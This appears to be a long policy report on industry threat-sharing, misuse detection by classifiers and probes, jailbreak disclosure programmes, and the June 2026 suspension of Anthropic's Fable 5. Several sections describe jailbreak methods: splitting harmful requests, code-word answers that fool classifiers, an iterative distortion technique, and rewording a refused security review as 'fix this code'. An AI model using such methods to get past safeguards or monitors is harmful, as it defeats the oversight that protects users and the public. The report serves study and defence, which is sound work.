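StopNCII is a hash database for people whose intimate images someone has shared, or might share, without their consent. The person's own device computes the hash, so the image never leaves the device. This protects the victim, but it also means nobody can check the image before its hash enters the database. A participating platform sees the image only if someone posts it, and then has to judge whether it is intimate at all.

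The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023. Lantern's members share hashes and other "signals" about child sexual exploitation, including web addresses, account details, keywords and prompts for generative AI. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals for that year: 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes, 32,729 keywords and AI prompts, and 6,941 pieces of account information. The Tech Coalition doesn't give a separate number for prompts.

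Lantern has the most detailed rules of these arrangements. Before uploading a signal, a company must review it manually, label it, and have evidence of a breach of its own child-safety policy. A company that receives the signal must do its own investigation before acting, and Lantern doesn't support automatic enforcement. When a suspect is a minor, members take extra care to verify the facts and share the signal only with the company concerned.

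In 2025 Lantern's members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content as a result of signals. The Tech Coalition calls these figures a minimum, because reporting was voluntary and 26 of the 31 companies took part. It doesn't say how many signals were wrong. Members deleted 44,210 signals during the year, some because the retention period had ended and others perhaps because they were mistaken. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deletion, so nobody can tell how many were deleted for each reason.

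### Does the model work for AI?

The case for copying these arrangements in AI rests on four premises:

- The same harmful thing turns up at several companies.
- A short fingerprint is enough to recognise it.
- The fingerprint gives away nothing sensitive.
- Each company can still decide for itself what to do about a match.

A terrorist video satisfies all four reasonably well. The things that AI developers want to warn one another about are more varied.

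Shared hash databases can help once AI-generated abusive images begin to circulate, because copies turn up on many platforms and a program can hash them like any other picture. An AI developer could also check pictures that users upload for editing against the child-protection databases. But a shared database only limits the spread of a particular image, since the person who made it can generate more.

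Lantern's members have approached this problem by sharing the addresses of services that make the images. In 2025 they shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse material, all of them web addresses, up from 327 in 2024. The most common type led to an "undressing" service, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Social media companies supplied all of these signals. The Tech Coalition plans to bring in more companies that offer AI products, which would have information that social media companies can't see, such as the wording of the request.

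Hashes of abusive images can also reveal more about the pictures than their users once assumed. Kramer quoted GIFCT's assurance that nobody could reverse-engineer a hash to recreate the picture. Ofcom is less confident, because researchers have used machine learning to turn hashes into images that resemble the originals. Microsoft had made a similar promise about the PhotoDNA hash function. According to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), the evidence on PhotoDNA is mixed, and some researchers have found that its hashes resist attempts to work out what a picture contains. Even a blurred reconstruction could hurt a victim, so database operators have good reason to restrict access to hashes as well as pictures.

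Jailbreak prompts are much harder to recognise. PDQ tolerates small changes to a picture by ignoring fine detail, but one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A developer could instead compare numerical summaries of what prompts mean. It would again have to choose a threshold for how similar two items must be to match, and innocent requests would lie closer to harmful ones. A nurse and a poisoner might ask about an overdose in nearly the same words. An attacker could also keep rewording a prompt until it fell outside the threshold.

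A fingerprint of a jailbreak also has little value to the company that receives it. The company needs the prompt itself, preferably with many variations, to test its own model or train a classifier. Developers can share such material only with companies they trust to keep it secret, which favours a small group. A hash database, by contrast, becomes more useful with every platform that joins.

Sharing information about suspect accounts has produced some of Lantern's clearest successes. In one case, Meta shared signals from a child abuse investigation, and the payment company Block found 18 linked accounts on its Cash App service. In another, signals from Twitch led Meta to a football coach in the UK, whom police later arrested. The Tech Coalition chose these cases, so they are evidence that sharing can work but not of how often it does.

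An exact hash can match an email address or phone number, but it protects the owner's privacy poorly because someone can hash every possible phone number and see which result matches. Ofcom warns that a hash of personal data can itself count as personal data, in which case the company must meet the same legal requirements for storing and sharing it.

Accounts are also harder to judge independently. A platform that receives a link to an abusive picture can look at the picture. An AI developer warned that a customer is running a romance scam may find only requests to translate affectionate messages in its own logs. It then has to choose between trusting the company that sent the warning and leaving the account open. If developers act on such warnings without evidence of their own, one company's mistake can lock a person out of several services. Lantern requires every company to investigate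 for itself, but this reduces the danger only when the company has relevant evidence to examine.

Findings about dangerous capabilities can't be shared as hashes. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can guide a beginner through part of making a biological weapon. Other companies' models may have the same ability, so a warning would be valuable, but there is no file, account or fixed wording to fingerprint. The other companies need to know which tests the developer ran and what counted as success. Those details could help an attacker, and they may also reveal to competitors how capable the model is.

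AI developers therefore have good reason to join the existing databases of images and links, but little reason to build one for prompts. They need a confidential channel for jailbreaks and capabilities, where specialists can exchange the material itself.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum set up a channel of this kind through an agreement its members signed in March 2025. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum limits sharing to vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and other ways round a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to access a model without authorisation or to manipulate it, along with information about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with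 biological weapons or cyberattacks.

This scope covers some kinds of documented misuse better than others. The people who used stolen keys to sell access to Microsoft's image service would fit, because they broke into accounts and got around filters. The Cambodian scam network probably wouldn't, since it needed no obvious jailbreak, break-in or dangerous capability. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that each warning reaches a team that can use it, and leaves more ordinary harms to other channels. An AI developer with evidence about a scammer may therefore have to contact other companies one by one, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI.

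The agreement also restricts how members may use the information they receive. They may use it to improve safeguards, detect threats, test models, prepare for incidents and do safety research. They may also create artificial training examples from it to close a known gap in a model's safety, which would be impossible with hashes.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared information in all three categories. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have a harmful or a legitimate purpose. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

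The Forum doesn't disclose how many warnings members have shared or how long they took to arrive, and it hasn't described a single case. It also doesn't say whether all six companies contribute or some mostly receive. The public therefore can't tell whether the agreement has stopped an attack or whether members mainly exchange jailbreaks they would soon have found themselves. Some secrecy is unavoidable while a weakness is unfixed, but a yearly count of warnings wouldn't help an attacker. The Tech Coalition publishes a yearly count for Lantern, which covers a subject at least as sensitive.

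Competition law is another reason for members to be careful. They are direct rivals, and authorities would object if they used safety meetings to coordinate prices or release dates, or to agree on which customers to refuse. The limits on permitted uses help keep the exchange away from these subjects. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements comply with antitrust rules and protect intellectual property. A company that learns how a competitor's safeguards fail may also learn how they work, so members have a commercial reason to share less than they could.

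Fear of liability can discourage companies from sending or receiving warnings. A company that warns others about a flaw creates a record that it knew of the flaw, which someone could later use in a lawsuit. A company that receives a warning and doesn't act on it creates a similar record. The Forum argues that members need clearer legal protection. This would probably increase sharing, but if legislators drafted it too broadly, a company could avoid responsibility for a weakness by telling its competitors about it.

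The Forum has published less about privacy. It permits members to use shared information to build profiles of threat actors, which could include details about individual users. Neither its February update nor its May issue brief explains how a person wrongly suspected by one company could find out or appeal. If members share account details, they would do well to adopt Lantern's requirements that someone check the evidence before sending it and that the recipient investigate before acting.

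The Forum plans to try the arrangement with leading AI developers outside its membership. Each new participant could close a gap that an attacker might use, but could also leak a working jailbreak. The Forum could first send a new participant a description of the type of weakness and the model behaviour to test for, then share the working prompts once that company had shown it could protect them.

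## How developers find out that a model is being misused

Developers find misuse by screening conversations as they happen and searching stored ones afterwards. They also hear about it from users, researchers, other companies, governments and journalists. Automated screening covers the most conversations, but it produces far more false alarms than real findings.

### Classifiers that run during a conversation

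A live classifier checks a request, and often the answer too, while the model is still generating the answer. This makes it the only source of detection that can stop a harmful answer before the user has all of it.

Classifiers that read only the question or only the answer are easier to fool than those that read both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scattered them through a longer text, and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Anthropic's researchers responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together.

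A probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal calculations instead of its text, which uses less compute. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one to recognise help with cyberattacks. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless sessions would trigger an alert. They had chosen harmless sessions that were difficult to classify, so the rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower, but even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms on a large service.

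### Why most alerts are false

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

This is the base-rate problem. The classifier rarely misjudges a conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Catching every harmful conversation would add only five true alerts. At five minutes per alert, checking one day's alerts would take about 840 hours, which would require more than 100 full-time reviewers.

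The problem also appears when misuse is much more common. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial filter for harmful text. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of the filter's flags would be correct in three categories, including bullying and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information). In three other categories the filter flagged no harmless messages, but the test had fewer than 120 harmless English examples in each, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Confirming a rate of 0.1% takes several thousand harmless examples without a false flag.

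### What a second review stage changes

Many developers pass flagged conversations to a slower, more careful second stage. If that stage keeps 95% of the true alerts, the number of false alerts left still depends on how often it repeats the first stage's mistakes.

| Review | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
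| Second stage repeats 1% of false alerts | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Second stage repeats 10% | about 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Second stage repeats 30% | about 90 | about 3,000 | 3% |

In the best case, two people can check a day's alerts, but this means missing about five conversations in addition to the five that the first stage never passed on.

The 1% figure assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that if the first stage wrongly flags a harmless conversation, the second is no more likely to flag it than any other harmless conversation. This assumption is optimistic because the first stage will wrongly flag some conversations with security engineers testing their own networks and novelists writing about a poisoning, and the second stage may flag them for the same reasons.

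AI models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Neither study tested misuse detection, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they are a good reason not to estimate how often two models will both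 be wrong by multiplying their error rates.

A second stage that works differently from the first should help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. They tested on jailbreak attempts, so the result is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms. A human reviewer also makes different errors from a program, but a reviewer who has just dismissed 99 false alerts may dismiss the real one too.

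In December 2025, Anthropic tried a two-stage system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, out of 10 million exchanges, the second stage would check about 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct.

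A developer can tolerate a classifier's mistake when the only consequence is one blocked answer. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Fable 5, for example, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model. The same evidence would not justify banning a customer.

### Why some misuse shows up only in stored conversations

Reviewing an account's conversations together helps with the base-rate problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per conversation, a harmless user who holds 20 conversations has about a 2% chance of triggering an alert, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering two or more if false alerts are independent. They are not entirely independent, since some harmless users, such as professional security testers, look suspicious every day. Even so, several alerts on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single alert.

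Some misuse becomes visible only across several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from the company's own staff. An attacker may also send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until one works, and each failure looks trivial by itself. A developer can connect such requests only if it has kept the earlier ones.

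Many business customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, from 9 June 2026. Anthropic would store prompts and answers for 30 days and then delete them, unless its automated systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. Staff could not read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could look at flagged material, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

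These limits reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain people are allowed to see. A customer may also have to rewrite contracts and tell its own clients about every new company that holds their data. The stored material is also a target for thieves. Axios reported in August that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

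In September Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement, less than three months after the launch and a month after OpenAI had announced an alternative, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches the records for patterns, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the kind of detection that it had called essential a month earlier.

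The replacement works well when access keys are stolen, as in the ShinyHunters thefts, because customers want to know if a thief is using their account. It works much less well when the customer is dishonest, because the people who review the alerts may be the ones misusing the model.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different arrangement. Software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can then act against the account, but its staff can't read the conversations to check whether the alert was right. The customer can send evidence to support an appeal. This protects privacy but removes the human check that would catch many false alerts, so the software has to be very accurate. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*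 pointed out that outsiders could not test OpenAI's central claim before the company published the technical details. OpenAI makes one exception and keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

### From first signal to account bans

Developers' threat reports describe how they found misuse campaigns, but often omit the dates outsiders need to judge how quickly the developers acted. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is more precise than most. It describes a group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

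Anthropic first detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The attackers behind it had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and had divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Their sustained activity exposed them. At the peak of this activity, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match.

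Confirmation took longer, as Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how large the campaign was and who was behind it. During those ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified victims, and worked with the authorities. Early bans limit the damage, but they can also alert attackers who still have other accounts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighed that benefit against the risk.

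Anthropic published the case on 13 November, about two months after the first signal, and the next day corrected its figure for the speed of the requests. The company gave no start date for the campaign. The ten days therefore cover only the investigation, and nobody outside the company can tell how long the attackers had worked unnoticed.

In a 2026 case, OpenAI first learned of a Cambodian scam network through a lead from WhatsApp, then investigated and issued bans. The scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of targets. OpenAI published its account on 31 July and dated the disruption only to "earlier this year", so the time between the lead and the bans is unknown.

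When operators use a model for administrative work, they can expose a campaign that its public output would not reveal. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which set out how they planned to avoid detection on social media. Earlier that year, ChatGPT had refused to help a user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the same user asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of operations, about which OpenAI would have learned little from the refused request alone.

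Threat reports are a poor guide to how much misuse there is. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a count of detected accounts can rise because misuse has grown or because detection has improved. In the cases covered by its September 2026 report, which run from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. Their safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those nine months.

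### What people outside the company notice

Users can report answers that no classifier flagged, using a button in the product. But the person misusing a model has no reason to report the misuse, and the victim often doesn't use the model. The forms can also be too crude. Two safety researchers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, tried Google's in 2026 and described the results in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method that had produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. The people who reported the Christchurch video had a similar problem, because the category they chose determined how quickly anyone reviewed the report.

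Other companies see parts of a campaign that the developer can't. WhatsApp could see scammers approaching their victims, while OpenAI could see the drafting and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. Microsoft and Anthropic also had different evidence about a way of stealing data from hotel guests over Wi-Fi. Microsoft described the method in July 2026, and in September Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used it and had automated much of its work with Claude.

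Governments can have intelligence about attackers that no company has, but they normally need the developer's logs to connect that intelligence to an account. Governments can also learn of a weakness from someone else's research, as the US government did from the Amazon researchers' report that led to the suspension of Fable 5.

Journalists and independent investigators find misuse by talking to victims and perpetrators. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members to jailbreak AI models. A developer might find some of the resulting conversations without learning who wrote them. But press reports usually come late and seldom include the prompts or account details that a developer needs to find the users.

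### Disclosure programmes and their critics

Through a disclosure programme, outsiders report weaknesses to the developer, sometimes for a reward known as a bug bounty. The developer can learn from these reports that a jailbreak works, but has to search its stored conversations to find out whether anyone has used it to do harm.

AI companies first paid for jailbreak reports on a small scale. Anthropic ran an early invitation-only programme that offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. By August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal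 jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google's reward programme for AI flaws covers security problems but not jailbreaks, which the company encourages researchers to report by other means. Google argues that a programme built for ordinary software bugs is unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because blocking a known method is much easier than making a model resist new ones. Even if a full repair takes years, developers benefit from knowing which methods work today.

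The two researchers also object to the terms of existing programmes. The bounties for chemical, biological and nuclear risks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy is sensible until a jailbreak is fixed, but Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and it is unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers refuse to sign, and many publish on social media instead, where the developer and potential attackers learn of the method at the same time.

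Developers also decide for themselves how serious a report is and when to repair the weakness. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several of them. In his experience, developers listen but dispute the severity, set the timetable alone and don't guarantee any action. Companies have an interest in calling a finding minor, but they also have a better reason to keep some control, because a hasty repair can harm ordinary users. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 blocked the reported method but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also argued that the industry had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks were most urgent.

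Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, run through HackerOne, a company that manages vulnerability reports. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the programme, but point out that Anthropic has no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons, where they consider the need at least as great.

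One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a public standard, notify every affected developer and set a period of secrecy before publication. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for software since 1988, passing reports of flaws to the companies that can fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends the center reports about AI systems. A clearinghouse would give researchers some leverage over how quickly developers fix flaws. But it would also hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, so a leak could do more damage than one from any single developer.

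### Models that people run privately

Most of these methods work only when the developer runs the model. When people run downloaded weights on their own computers, their use doesn't pass through the developer's classifiers or logs, so the developer can't screen it live or analyze it later. The developer doesn't know how many people use the model, let alone how many misuse it.

Outsiders can still notice the results, such as a phishing email, a fake image or a break-in. They may suspect someone used AI, but they can seldom tell which model, and they never see the requests the model refused or the plans that came to nothing. A disclosure programme can reveal weaknesses in a published model, but the developer can't make people install the fix.

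Threat reports therefore leave out an unknown amount of misuse, probably including that of more careful users. OpenAI has reported that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese models, and it could not explain why the two groups it caught in June 2026 had used ChatGPT instead. A ban may persuade such a group to switch to a local model. If the group stops using the service, the developer can't tell whether it has given up or is running another model on its own machines.

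## Judging how serious a finding is, and the Fable 5 suspension

When a developer learns of a weakness in its model, or of someone exploiting one, it has to decide how serious the problem is, based on how much harm the finding makes possible and how soon. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government judged the same finding very differently, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

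### What counts towards severity

The existence of a jailbreak is weak evidence of danger, because every model has some. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Skilled testers also find jailbreaks quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic disclosed in its own document about Fable 5 that the institute got past the model's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer automated tasks. If a single jailbreak were grounds for withdrawal, neither model could have stayed on the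 market.

CNAS links the faster pace to a method the institute developed in February 2026. The attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses and adds random distortions until some get through. The share that gets through is the score. The attacker then gradually removes the distortions while revising the wording to keep the score high, until the prompts read normally and still work. Developers can expect a steady supply of jailbreaks from methods like this, so they need a way to rank them.

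A finding's novelty is a poor guide to its severity. A new technique may give users only what a search engine already offers, while a familiar one may do great harm when someone tries it on a stronger model. Press coverage isn't much better, since it depends on who is involved. But a finding does become more serious when working instructions become public, because more people can then use them.

### From release to withdrawal

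Anthropic had considered its Mythos models too dangerous for general release since April 2026, because they could find unknown flaws in software and link them into complete attacks. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that the programme strained relations with the government. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reports they cite.

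On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. A person close to Anthropic went further in the Miami Herald, saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Both accounts come from sources close to Anthropic.

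Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios doesn't name them or describe what they had found.

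There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Herrera and Nolan describe a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, but 90 minutes is far too short to train and test a new classifier. The reports of the deadline rely on sources close to Anthropic.

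The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the reported deadline. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

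The worldwide shutdown may have been the purpose of the order rather than a side effect of a badly fitting rule. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the order meant taking the models offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

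Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The new letter exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but it did not exempt Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Wednesday 1 July.

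### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version the day after the shutdown. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. By his account, Amodei said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused to fix it, and the administration then reluctantly issued the controls. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a similar description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the episode would not have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

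The government also says it did its own analysis rather than simply taking Amazon's word. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's unit for testing AI models, but he did not give the results or a date. The official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention, which could mean before the order or after it. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the 1 p.m. ultimatum that Anthropic's source described.

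Kessler also confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review, and said the law didn't require one. A wide review still followed, with the NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office joining the technical talks. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate and asked for more before the agencies gave their approval.

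Anthropic objected on the evening of the shutdown that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order and found that other public models could do the same things without any bypass. The company supports letting the government block unsafe models, provided that the process is transparent and based on technical facts, but it argued that this order met neither condition. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. Sacks's charge that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak remains disputed. Amodei did argue that the finding was minor, and Bove cites a Politico report that he resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but neither is quite the same as refusing to fix the jailbreak. According to the US official, Anthropic arrived in Washington keen to prove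 that it had already resolved the problem.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. His source did not explain how, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Some observers linked the order to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

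Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether answering a prompt exports a model, since the user never receives the weights or code. The department could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but under the department's own rules, the mere possibility of obtaining a technology doesn't count as a release.

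### Did the finding justify withdrawing the model?

A good case for suspending Fable 5 for everyone would have to show that its safeguards had failed and that the failure gave attackers something they didn't already have. It would also have to show that no narrower measure would have worked in time, and that the suspension prevented more harm than it caused.

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something it had refused to do. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report at Anthropic's request, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked the model to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned the output into scripts that tested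 the repairs, which took several more steps, some done by hand. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are.

Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. She argued that finding, fixing and testing are defenders' everyday work, and that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Anthropic took a position between hers and the government's, calling the behaviour a borderline case within its safety margin.

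After the model returned, Anthropic published categories of use that help in judging how serious the finding is. The company blocks prohibited uses, such as ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), because criminals and professional testers both do this and Anthropic can't yet tell them apart. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks others as a precaution. It intends to allow benign uses, such as debugging.

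Most of what Amazon obtained seems to belong in the two milder categories. But Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Its statement on the night of the shutdown had not mentioned this. Anthropic aims to block automatic exploit writing, so that output is hard to describe as purely defensive, and the safeguards did fail, though perhaps only slightly.

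The evidence that attackers gained anything is much weaker. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the flaws described in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest, could produce the single exploit demonstration. An attacker could therefore have got this help from other models without a jailbreak.

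Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders found it plausible. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, reported that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They wrote that models of the Mythos class were very good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The letter is evidence of experts' views on AI models in general, not on Amazon's report, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Kahn also repeated an unnamed source's suggestion that Anthropic had inflamed matters by choosing her, because the administration considered her a partisan opponent, but her politics don't affect whether Haiku can write the exploit.

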